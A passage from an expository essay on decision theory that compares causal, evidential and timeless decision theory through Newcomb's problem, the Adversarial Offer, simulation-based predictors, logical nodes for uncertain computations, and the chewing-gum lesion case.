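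The new program therefore takes one box when the forecast rests on observations made after seven, and both boxes when it rests on earlier ones. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, which gives the successor its nickname, describes the instant of its creation as having "magical significance" for it. The program takes both boxes in the earlier case even if the Predictor could already tell at six that the agent would rewrite itself at seven and what the new program would do. A program that took one box regardless of the hour would usually find the million in both cases. An agent following CDT gives this no weight when it rewrites itself, because at seven it cannot cause what the Predictor saw at six.

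CDT therefore treats two problems with the same boxes, sums and accuracy in opposite ways because the examination happens at different times. A causal theorist can reply that the timing matters, since the agent can influence the box's contents before the examination but not after it. Joyce accepts that CDT recommends committing early, but a disposition worth acquiring may still lead to irrational acts later.

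An agent can want a different decision procedure even when nothing is wrong with its present one. Whatever theory it started with, an agent that expected to meet the Alphabetical Box would want to become an alphabetiser. Reflective consistency is therefore a reasonable demand only if it is restricted to some class of fair problems. Yudkowsky restricts it to decision-determined problems, so the argument about Rachel applies here too.

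### Selling boxes to causal theorists

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent misses out on money but never loses any, because an agent who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case where CDT's failure is harder to excuse. They concede that no theory can earn the most in every situation, because anyone can offer a prize for using a rival theory. They object that a CDT agent will accept a loss it could have avoided by walking away.

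In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may purchase one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them believe that her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys, then, the chance that it holds the $3 is 25%, and on average he makes

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT uses this figure and recommends buying nothing. CDT uses the probability that the money is in a box *before* the buyer takes his own choice as evidence. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted that he would buy it, and likewise for box 2, so

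p(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

p(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the two sums total 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 50% or more. By CDT's calculation, buying the corresponding box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer pays his dollar. He then sees which box he has bought, infers that it is probably empty, and regrets the purchase.

Oesterheld and Conitzer next turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He knows that he will follow CDT and buy one, at an expected loss of $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He would have lost nothing if he had turned down both offers.

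#### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

The seller needs very little skill at forecasting the buyer's choice, though a causal theorist might deny that anyone could do it well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then loses 5.5 cents on average, while by CDT's calculation he gains at least five cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code can predict its choice perfectly.

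The buyer could toss a coin. If the seller can't foresee the result, he has at least an even chance of picking a full box, and makes at least $0.50 on average. But orthodox CDT doesn't require him to, since it never rates the coin above the better of the two boxes. The seller can watch for coins, and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then *cause* the boxes to be empty, so CDT would advise against it, and the buyer would face the original offer again.

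#### Must a causal theorist buy a box?

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that this version of CDT uses the wrong probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer choose by the beliefs he held before he deliberated, but Schwarz thinks an act should look best by the beliefs the agent has when he chooses. A buyer who has settled on box 1 expects it to be empty and would prefer box 2, and vice versa. If he has settled on neither, he expects both to be full. None of the three options is therefore ratifiable, in Jeffrey's term, so Schwarz would have him remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an evidentialist, and has no reason to pay the $0.20.

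If the seller can foresee how it will end, this version of CDT gives no stable advice. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who said that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. His reply means that CDT doesn't recommend a bad purchase, but also that it gives no clear advice in a case where most people would keep their money.

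Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves suggest that the buyer could avoid this problem by considering several sets of probabilities and judging each act by the set that makes it look worst. Each box then looks like a bad buy, because it is probably empty under at least one set. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is still better than one-boxing under every set. However, the buyer no longer maximises expected utility in its usual form.

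#### Does the two-day loss matter?

A causal theorist may also say that nobody should expect choices on different days to be consistent. Ahmed disagrees, arguing that whatever makes it wrong to choose an act you know will leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative also makes it wrong to choose such a *sequence* of acts. Schwarz disputes this in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. After all, CDT's advice about Newcomb's problem also changes over time, and causal theorists can explain why: the agent can no longer influence the box once the Predictor has examined them. If both boxes are transparent, EDT's advice changes in a similar way once the agent has seen what they hold.

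That explanation doesn't apply to the $0.20. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and what the buyer can influence doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday. CDT's advice changes only because it has him forecast his purchase on Monday and choose it on Tuesday. A causal theorist who finds this acceptable still has to deal with the single offer, which involves no sequence of choices.

Schwarz finds a case of Gallow's more puzzling. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle (A for B, B for C, C for A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it predicted you would end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Suppose you took A. If the predictor expected you to swap, A holds the debt and B holds nothing. If it expected you to keep A, A holds nothing and B holds $100. Either way B is worth $100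 more than A, so CDT recommends paying the $60 to swap. Yet people who swap nearly always get an empty box and lose $60, while evidentialists keep their first box and break even.

Schwarz answers that the predictor treated the two groups differently from the start, putting a debt in the first box of those who would swap and nothing in the first box of those who wouldn't. The set-up therefore disfavours causal theorists, though more subtly than Newcomb's problem does. This is Rachel's reply again, and it is no weaker here than there. But a causal theorist who relies on it must accept that she will keep paying $60 for empty boxes.

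### Problems aimed at TDT

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, considers which problems are fair tests of TDT. It sets aside a plainly unfair one, in which the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who runs TDT and fills it for everyone else, and presents two others as no less fair than Newcomb's.

In the first, the Predictor announces that before the agent came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual. A TDT agent reasons that the simulation ran the same computation it is running, so the two will choose alike. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent, whose own choice was not simulated, can work out that the simulated TDT agent took one box and that the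 opaque box is therefore full. It takes both and gets $1,001,000. If the Predictor raises the sum in the transparent box to nearly $1,000,000, the CDT and EDT agents get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

In the second problem, the agent may take only one of ten boxes. The Predictor has run simulations to find the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, and has put $1,000,000 in it, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. A TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, with an equal chance for each box. All the boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, which the TDT agent takes one time in ten, or less often if there are more boxes. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1.

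The post's author regards both problems as fair because the reward depends on which boxes the agent takes and not on how it decides. Some commenters agreed that they pass Yudkowsky's test and concluded that the test was too weak. Others replied that TDT agents do not face the same problem as everyone else, since only they have to allow for being the simulation. Here are the payoffs in the first problem as TDT calculates them, with Newcomb's problem and a perfect Predictor for comparison:

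| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, any agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Simulation problem, TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Simulation problem, any other agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the simulation problem, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 to one agent and $1,001,000 to another, so the outcome depends on which program the agent runs as well as on what it chooses. The problem is therefore not decision-determined. By definition, nobody can beat Gloria at a decision-determined problem, but if the Predictor simulated *her*, she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and everyone else would get $1,001,000 by taking both. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the Predictor forecasts the choice of whichever agent is facing the boxes.

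This defence of TDT has a weakness, because whether the problem is fair by TDT's standard depends on whether one already accepts TDT's account of what a choice determines. The $1,000 in the middle row is what a TDT agent gets if the simulation takes both boxes whenever the agent does. A causal theorist would write $1,001,000 there, because the simulation has finished, the opaque box is full, and the agent could take the other box as well. On her reading, all agents face the same payoffs, the problem is fair, and the TDT agent needlessly gives up $1,000.

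One commenter described a version that doesn't single out any agent. The Predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. The CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000 (the comment mistakenly gives $500,500). The TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000. It would do worse by taking both, because the simulated TDT agent would do the same and both the CDT and TDT agents would then get $1,000. The CDT agent does better only because TDT agents take one box.

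The post also discusses whether a TDT agent that expected such problems would want to turn itself into a CDT agent. This would be awkward for TDT, which Yudkowsky recommends partly for its reflective consistency. If the simulated agent has the same chance to rewrite itself, it would make the same change and leave the opaque box empty, so the real agent would gain nothing by changing. If the Predictor always simulates the original program, the rewritten agent collects an extra $1,000.

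A defender of TDT can say that its agents do as well in these problems as anything running their program could, and that others do better only because the Predictor did not simulate them. Rachel says much the same about Irene. Yudkowsky's supporters have to say that the cases differ because Rachel would have had a million in her account if she had refused, while the TDT agent would not get $1,001,000 whatever it chose. This comparison treats Rachel's choice as determining a prediction the psychologist had already made, and the TDT agent's choice as determining the result of a simulation that had already finished.

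## Treating a choice as the result of a computation

Yudkowsky argues from arithmetic that a present choice can settle a prediction already made. Two machines that work out the same sum will show the same answer even if neither affects the other, and someone who hasn't done the sum is unsure about both displays for the same reason. TDT treats an agent's choice as the result of a computation, like the answer to the sum.

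*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified calculation, whose answer is already fixed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with ordinary uncertainty using the example of an observer who knows a computer's program. She may be unsure of the output because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see, which no amount of thinking will reveal. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and she hasn't had time to work it out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an extreme case, an agent that knows the laws of physics and the starting state of the world but can work out only very roughly what follows from them.

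### How the idea became public

People on LessWrong discussed TDT for some time without having seen it. In August 2009 Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum, saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon and posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks an agent to think of itself as a program, S, and to consider what follows if S returns one output rather than another. Every program that calls S, or a logically equivalent routine, as a subroutine will receive that output. Dai's proposal grew into updateless decision theory, a rival and successor to TDT.

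Dai also asked why Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned earlier that TDT "mainly had to do with logical uncertainty", which would have spared people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky answered that he had been saving the idea for a PhD thesis or other publication, because anyone who had it could work out the rest fairly quickly. He then posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of what a reader would need to reconstruct the theory: the existing debate about Newcomb's problem, Pearl's causal diagrams, extra nodes in those diagrams for the unknown results of known computations, and a decision rule that intervenes on one such node. The extra nodes were the new part, and Yudkowsky argued for them at length in his 2010 paper.

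### Two calculators

The argument depends on a distinction between algorithms and computations. An algorithm, as programmers use the word, is a template whose output can vary with the values put into it. For example, "multiply by X" is an algorithm. Setting X to 987 and inputting 678 gives the *computation* 678 × 987, which has only one output because all its values are fixed. Yudkowsky assumes that the same computation has the same output wherever it runs. This assumption would be false of algorithms, since two agents could share a decision algorithm and still choose differently because they want different things or have seen different evidence.

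Suppose one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. At five o'clock on Tuesday each will multiply 678 by 987 and display the product, and they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer checks every transistor in both beforehand and is satisfied that they will multiply correctly. She doesn't work out the product herself, but a source she trusts tells her that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she has no reason to favour either.

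She should expect the two displays to match, but an ordinary causal diagram gives a different result. Say that one factory made both machines. Arrows then lead from the factory to each calculator, and from each calculator to its own display. The factory explains why the machines are alike, but she has already inspected them, and in this diagram the states of the machines screen off one display from the other. The displays are therefore independent:

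p(both show 669,186 | states of both machines) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Each of the two possible mismatches also gets 25%, so she would have to believe there is a 50% chance that two reliable machines will disagree about a product. The probability that both machines display 669,186 should be close to 50%.

Treating the two results as independent would be correct if they came from dice. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune, where people add it to a die roll of their own. The two totals are correlated only through the slips, so an observer who has read a slip learns nothing about the total on Neptune from hearing the total in Mongolia. With the calculators, the results are still correlated even after she has examined everything there is to examine beforehand.

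Looking for a further physical cause doesn't help. Altair replaces the calculators with a Mayan device of cords and pegs and an automatic abacus in Song-dynasty China. The builders of the two machines had no contact with each other. Altair then adds a node for any shared history that people might have missed, and shows that it no longer affects the calculation once the observer knows the state of each machine. The observer also can't treat the two displays as a single variable, since one machine might have a faulty carry mechanism while the other works.

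Yudkowsky's repair is a *logical node*, a variable that stands for the unknown result of an abstract computation. In this case it stands for the product of 678 and 987, and arrows lead from it to both displays. What a display shows now depends on the state of its machine and on the product. The observer gives each of the two candidate products a probability of 50%, and a sound calculator shows whichever is correct, so

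p(both show 669,186 | both sound) = 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 50%

If each machine had a 1% chance of showing the wrong one of the two numbers, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.99² + 0.5 × 0.01², or about 49%.

Nobody can observe the logical node directly, so the observer learns its value from something that depends on it, such as one of the displays, a pocket calculator, or a calculation on paper (678 × 1,000 − 678 × 13 = 669,186). Once she knows the value, any remaining doubts about the two displays are independent, because they concern only local accidents such as stray radiation hitting a circuit. The evidence can conflict, as when three slightly unreliable calculators in the 2009 post multiply 123 by 456 and two show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086. An observer would weigh the displays as evidence about the product, just as she would weigh symptoms as evidence about a hidden cause.

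Yudkowsky uses bets to show what the wrong diagram would cost. The prices and prizes below are his, and the last two columns give the average payout under each diagram, assuming that both machines are sound:

| The bet pays if | Price | Prize | Worth without the logical node | Worth with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669,186 | $1 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 | $0.10 | $100 | $25 | $0 |
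| Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168 | $2 | $2.10 | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

The two diagrams give the same predictions about a single display. But an observer whose diagram lacks the logical node would pay up to $25 for the second bet, which can win only if a machine breaks. She would also refuse to pay $2 for the third bet, even though exactly one of its two conditions must hold, which guarantees her a profit of ten cents.

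### Can a product have a probability?

Some statisticians would object that it makes no sense to give the product of two numbers a probability, because the product isn't random. Yudkowsky replies that probabilities describe what somebody doesn't know. A ball from a churning barrel of 30 red and 10 white balls has a 75% chance of being red, even if the laws of physics already determine which ball will come out. He adds that someone who has to act needs a probability. Suppose you must choose between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person with no time to multiply takes the first gamble, because its risk looks like 50%, while the second has a risk of about 94%. The product is 669,186, so the first gamble would be fatal, but it was still the better choice for someone who didn't know that.

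A harder, more technical objection is that the 50% breaks the ordinary rules of probability. Under those rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. As *Logical Induction* points out, every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2 in the logician's sense of "implies", so each must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Inductive Coherence* that a distribution obeying all the rules gives probability one to the actual output of any computation that finishes. Such a distribution must therefore give 100% to 669,186 as the answer to 678 × 987.

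Yudkowsky accepts that a reasoner who knew every consequence of its beliefs would not need logical nodes, which he treats as a way to manage without that knowledge. But he also defends probabilities with the *Dutch book* argument, according to which anyone who breaks the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. That argument doesn't straightforwardly support the 50% probability, because a bookmaker who has done the multiplication could sell the observer a bet on 669,168 that she would be certain to lose.

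*Logical Induction* deals with this by setting a weaker standard. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy that a computer can compute reasonably quickly makes unlimited profits from those prices without risking unlimited losses. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet it, and that the algorithm would learn, for example, to give a probability of about 10% to a far-off digit of π being a 7 if that digit is hard to predict. They call the result impractical because the algorithm wastes computing power and their guarantees mostly concern the very long run.

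Nothing like this existed in 2010, and Yudkowsky's paper offers no method for assigning probabilities to mathematical facts. He writes that "ask a human mathematician" will do for his purposes. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein still found no satisfactory theory of the subject in a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The gap matters less to the Newcomb argument, because the logical node makes the two displays match whether the observer gives 669,186 a probability of 50% or 80%.

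### Andy and his copy

Yudkowsky next treats the agent's decision as the output of a computation. A standard causal diagram doesn't show where an intervention comes from. Emptying a bucket over the pavement leaves the chance of rain unchanged only if the decision to pour doesn't depend on the weather. Someone who puts off the experiment until the rain stops will pour mostly on dry days. Clinical researchers assign patients to treatments by coin toss because their own choices might depend on how ill each patient looks. Experimenters therefore already treat their decisions as having causes, and Yudkowsky thinks a diagram of the world should include those causes.

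So far this calls only for an ordinary node with arrows leading into it. A *logical* node becomes necessary when the same decision computation runs in more than one place. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer, so that other people can copy it and run it again exactly. (He invites readers who doubt that this could happen to a human being to imagine some other species.)

At seven o'clock the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy and play it a recording that says they have already either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and asks it to choose. They then fill the box or leave it empty by applying the usual rule to the copy's choice. At eight o'clock the original Andy, who has heard the same recording, makes his choice.

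This preserves the timing of Newcomb's problem, but it is no longer mysterious that the Predictor gets the answer right. The simulated Andy and the original could choose differently only if one of the computers went wrong. The diagram has five main nodes:

- **Andy at seven** is his physical state when the experimenters copy him. Arrows lead from it to the simulated Andy and to Andy at eight.
- **Andy's computation** is the logical node. It stands for the answer that his way of deciding gives in this situation, and arrows lead from it to the same two nodes.
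- **The simulated Andy** takes one box or both, and an arrow leads from him to the opaque box.
- **The opaque box** is full or empty.
- **Andy at eight** takes one box or both. No arrow leads from him to the opaque box.

Suppose an observer has examined Andy completely at seven, can't work out what he will decide, and puts the chance that he takes one box at 60%. Without the logical node, the simulated Andy and the original would be independent and would have a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% chance of disagreeing. With the node, there is a 60% chance that both take one box and the opaque box is full, and a 40% chance that both take two and it is empty. Andy can use the same diagram and figures to guess what he will do before he has finished deciding.

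### What the diagram does not settle

The diagram so far gives only probabilities. Yudkowsky stresses that someone could accept it as a guide to what to believe about Andy without adopting TDT's rule for choosing. But he thinks it poses a problem for causal theorists, and gives the example of Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand games. When another player takes only one box, Bob confidently expects that box to hold a million. On his own turn, he cuts the arrows leading into his act and concludes that the box will be empty even if he takes only that one.

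Yudkowsky has two complaints about this. The first is that Bob has replaced a diagram that correctly predicted a thousand games with a different one, just for himself. The second is that, if the Predictor works by simulation, Bob is imagining that one computation gives two different answers, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 is 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

A causal theorist can reply that Bob cuts the arrows to find out what his act would bring about, not to forecast the act, and that everyone makes the same cut to work out what a bucket of water does. She can also deny that Bob is imagining anything contradictory. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, distinguish two senses of intervening on what a program does. A physical intervention changes what happens in a single machine without affecting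 others that run the same program, while a logical intervention changes what the program does everywhere. Pearl's notion of causality is the physical one. If Bob means his supposition in that sense, it is no stranger than supposing that somebody has tampered with the display on Neptune. Yudkowsky then has to argue that Bob is asking the wrong question, and he can't show that with a diagram they both accept.

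### Predictors that do not run a copy

Most imaginable Predictors wouldn't simulate anyone exactly, and they may not need to. Yudkowsky recalls the story that when a teacher told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, he saw that the answer was 5,050 without adding them one by one. A Predictor might similarly leave out details that don't affect Andy's choice. If the real Andy is in a room with green walls, the Predictor could simulate him in a million rooms of other colours, find that 999 in every thousand of these Andys take one box, and predict with 99.9% confidence that the real one will too.

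If a shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's own deliberation, one logical node can stand for both. If the answers are only very likely to match, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attaches probabilities to it. For a Predictor with 90% accuracy, the forecast is one-boxing with 90% probability if Andy's computation yields one-boxing, and 10% if it yields two-boxing. He points the arrow this way because changing how Andy decides would change the forecast, but not vice versa. He admits that this reasoning is somewhat ad hoc.

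### Problems with the logical node

Yudkowsky uses an arrow from a mathematical result to a display on Neptune to represent people's uncertainty about a computation, which he says behaves like uncertainty about a hidden cause. Learning what one display shows changes what to expect of the other, but not if the product is already known. He denies that the arrow means numbers push electrons around. He adds that fundamental physics has no place for calculators either, yet a diagram with a node for "calculator" still gives good predictions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) likewise takes no position on whether computations exist in their own right.

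Yudkowsky concedes that causal diagrams are also awkward for representing mathematics. Suppose that A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, each with some chance of failure. Someone who knows that A happened is still unsure about D, and would learn something from hearing that B happened. If instead A *implies* B, B implies C and C implies D, someone who knows A and has followed the proof is already certain of D, so hearing about B adds nothing. Causal diagrams are designed for the first pattern and don't naturally represent the second. Yudkowsky considers a decision theory without causal networks beyond the scope of his paper.

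The least developed part is how an agent would know where to put the nodes. The 2009 post lists the difficult cases, including computations that depend on other computations and computations that reason about others without simulating them. Yudkowsky excuses the gap partly by arguing that older versions of CDT simply assume all the counterfactuals they need. Altair describes an ideal agent that would go through its whole picture of the world, group together the events that result from the same computation, and give each group a logical node, but no one had an algorithm for this.

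Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains why it is hard to identify everything in the world that depends on the agent's computation. An accurate model of the world might describe molecules rather than programs, and a list of molecules doesn't show which of them are running the agent's decision procedure. (Philosophers also dispute whether there is any fact about which computation a brain runs.) Even a method that found every exact copy of the agent would miss a machine built to do the opposite of whatever the agent does, although the machine's behaviour depends on the agent's computation as closely as a copy's does.

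## How timeless decision theory chooses in Newcomb's problem and the gum case

Once someone has placed the logical nodes, TDT's rule for choosing is short. The agent considers each possible output of the computation it is now running, works out the expected utility of the world given that output, and returns the output with the highest value. Let C be the logical node for the agent's own computation. In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT,

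TDT: value of a = Σ u(x) · p(x | C = a)

Where TDT uses "C = a", EDT uses the act itself and CDT uses do(a). Under TDT, the agent's movement depends on C, and so do other things, such as a simulation of the agent.

The agent can evaluate each option without first running C to completion, so the rule is not circular, even though C is the same computation that is working through the formula. The agent treats C's output as unknown, as the observer in the last section treated the product of two numbers, and works out what else would be true for each value the output might have. C then outputs the option that came out best.

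### Conditioning on the output or setting it

The formula follows Yudkowsky's wording in 2010, where the agent evaluates expected utility "conditional upon" the output of its computation. Altair treats the choice as an intervention instead. His agent makes the logical node its decision node, cuts any arrows leading into it, and then calculates as CDT would:

Altair's version: value of a = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(C = a))

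Yudkowsky had used both ideas. A three-sentence summary in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls for "surgery" on the node, which is Altair's procedure.

In most examples the two versions agree. An intervention only removes arrows that lead into a variable, and no physical event can change the result of a fixed calculation, so there is usually nothing to remove. The versions can disagree when the output depends on another *mathematical* fact. Suppose a stranger will give an agent $1,000 if a certain distant digit of π is even. The agent must raise its left hand or its right, and raising the left costs $1. It can't work out the digit, but it suspects that an obscure routine in its own code depends on it. So if it raises its left hand, it thinks the digit has a 60% chance of being even, and if it raises its right, a 40% chance.

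| | Left hand | Right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the output | $599 | $400 |
| Intervening on the output | $499 | $500 |

An agent that conditions on its own action pays a dollar for good news about a digit of π, even though paying can't change the digit. This problem has the same structure as the chewing-gum problem, with the digit in place of the gene.

It is hard to find a natural example. The LessWrong post *Is EDT correct* tries one in which the same physical law influences how many planets exist and whether the agent chews gum. The agent doesn't know how much weight a particular formal method of ranking hypotheses gives to that law, which is a mathematical question. The post calls the example a failure because the correlation should disappear once the agent takes into account what it already knows about its own thinking. This is the tickle defence again, with the same weakness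 that an agent may not know enough about its own thinking.

The conditional probability p(x | C = a) is undefined if the agent is already certain that it will do something else, because computing it requires dividing by the probability that C = a, which is then zero. Altair warns in a footnote against conditioning on impossible events. An intervention avoids the division because it sets the node's value directly, however unlikely that value was.

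### Newcomb's problem

In the version with Andy, the experimenters run an exact copy of him at seven, and the original chooses at eight. If Andy's computation returns one-boxing, the simulated Andy takes only the opaque box, the experimenters then fill the original's opaque box, and the original gets $1,000,000. If the computation returns two-boxing, the simulated Andy takes both boxes, the experimenters leave the original's opaque box empty, and the original gets $1,000. TDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box.

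CDT can use the same diagram and still recommend taking both boxes, because it intervenes downstream of the computation. It sets "Andy at eight" directly and cuts the arrow from the computation to that node, so the simulated Andy and the contents of the box don't change. TDT instead sets the computation, which affects both Andy's action and the contents of the box.

Next, let the Predictor be wrong once in a thousand games. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast, with a 99.9% chance that the forecast matches:

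One-boxing: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $0 = $999,000

Two-boxing: 0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000

EDT gives the same figures for a Predictor of that accuracy, and its threshold for one-boxing is also the same. With the usual sums of money, TDT recommends one-boxing if the forecast matches the computation's output more than 50.05% of the time.

The arrow is, as Yudkowsky says, somewhat ad hoc. If the Predictor simulates Andy exactly, the same computation runs twice, so one node clearly stands for both runs. A Predictor that uses a shortcut runs a different computation, whose result usually agrees with Andy's. Neither computation is part of the other, and nothing in arithmetic determines which result influences the other. Yudkowsky's test is whether changing one result would change the other. This is sensible, but it requires the kind of counterfactual judgement that the diagram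 was supposed to supply.

In Altair's version, the choice depends on the direction of the arrow between the forecast and Andy's computation. If the arrow ran from the forecast to the computation, intervening on the computation would cut it. The probability of a full box would then be the same for both outputs, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. Conditioning gives $999,000 for one-boxing and $2,000 for two-boxing in either direction. So an agent that conditions needs to know only how strongly the two results are correlated, while an agent that intervenes also needs a theory of which result depends on which.

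Some imperfect Predictors raise no such difficulty. Suppose the experimenters simulate Andy exactly but accidentally put the money in the wrong place once in a thousand games. The figures are the same, and the only uncertain arrow is the ordinary physical one from the simulated Andy's choice to what the experimenters put in the box.

### Why a TDT agent chews the gum

In the gum case, Yudkowsky models the gene as influencing *which* computation a person runs. Carriers might run one that gives some weight to a craving for gum, and non-carriers one that doesn't. The gene doesn't affect what either computation returns, just as a factory can determine whether a calculator multiplies or divides but can't affect the product of 678 and 987.

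A woman deciding whether to chew is already running one of these computations. She considers what would follow if it returned "chew" and if it returned "abstain". Neither answer alters which computation she was born to run, so her chance of having the gene, g, is the same in both calculations. With the death rates from Yudkowsky's table, her chances of dying are

Chewing: 89% × g + 8% × (1 − g)

Abstaining: 99% × g + 11% × (1 − g)

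Chewing is safer by 3 + 7g percentage points, which is between 3 and 10 for any value of g. TDT therefore recommends chewing the gum, for much the same reason as CDT.

Nozick's challenge was to name a difference between Newcomb's problem and the medical cases that justifies treating them differently. TDT's answer is that the forecast depends on what the agent's computation returns, while inheriting the gene does not, though both happen before the choice. Unlike the evidentialist's answer, this one doesn't depend on how strong the correlation is. Even if the gene were as strongly correlated with chewing as the forecast is with one-boxing, TDT would still recommend chewing the gum.

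### Does the answer depend on how the case is described?

It does, and the clearest way to see this is to swap the two mechanisms.

Suppose that before the woman was born, a geneticist simulated the decision she would make about gum. The geneticist implanted the gene with a probability of 90% if the simulated woman chewed and 10% if she abstained. The death rates and the correlation are the same as in the original example, but whether she has the gene now depends on the output of her decision computation. Under TDT, her chance of dying is 80.9% if she chews and 19.8% if she abstains, so TDT recommends abstaining.

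Suppose the Predictor in Newcomb's problem tests people for a gene that 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers carry, and fills the opaque box for carriers. It never examines anyone's reasoning. The gene affects which computation people run, but the box is full or empty regardless of what that computation returns, so TDT recommends taking both boxes.

| What settled the earlier event | TDT's advice about gum | TDT's advice about the boxes |
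|---|---|---|
| An inherited gene | Chew | Take both |
| A simulation of the agent's decision | Abstain | Take one |

CDT recommends chewing and taking both boxes in both rows. EDT recommends abstaining and taking one box in both rows if the agent has only the statistics to go on. Only TDT's advice changes with the mechanism, so its answer to Nozick doesn't depend on whether the problem involves medicine or money.

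I think this is a real answer, because the mechanism is a fact about the world that someone could investigate. But it means the usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't contain enough information to determine what TDT recommends, since a Predictor with an excellent record might be simulating people or testing their genes. If its method is uncertain, a small chance that it simulates people is enough to favor one-boxing. Let m be the probability that the forecast comes from an exact simulation, and suppose that it otherwise comes from the gene test. One-boxing gains an expected $1,000,000 × m and costs $1,000, so it is better whenever m is above one in a thousand.

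*The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a LessWrong post about the cigarette version of the gum case, finds no consensus on what the scenario is. In some versions, but not others, people can check whether they enjoy smoking. If the lesion interferes with reasoning, people who have it may be unable to follow some strategies, so it makes little sense to ask which one they should follow. Yudkowsky's description of the gum case avoids this problem because carriers and non-carriers both run a computation that can compare the options.

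It also lets the woman hold fixed which computation she is running, and she might not know. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to repair the cigarette case by supposing that agents can't read their own source code and that the part of them that holds beliefs has no information about what they want. Apply this to the gum. Carriers run program P and non-carriers run program Q, and the woman can't tell which of the two is hers. If C stands for "whatever my program returns", the gene does influence C, because it selects the program. The two versions of TDT then disagree. With the shares used before (half the population, 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene), she has these chances of dying:

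| | If she chews | If she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on what her program returns | 80.9% | 19.8% |
| Intervening on what her program returns | 48.5% | 55% |

If she conditions on the node, she gets the same advice as EDT, which is not to chew the gum. She can avoid this without intervening if she gives P and Q separate nodes and considers each program separately. If she is running P, she is a carrier whatever P returns, and chewing cuts her risk by ten percentage points. If she is running Q, chewing cuts it by three. So to get the recommendation to chew, she must either intervene on the node or stop using one node for both programs. Yudkowsky defines a computation as having all its values filled in, which favours separate nodes. But his definition doesn't explain how someone who knows so little about herself would know that P and Q were the candidates.

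### Arguments for varying the computation

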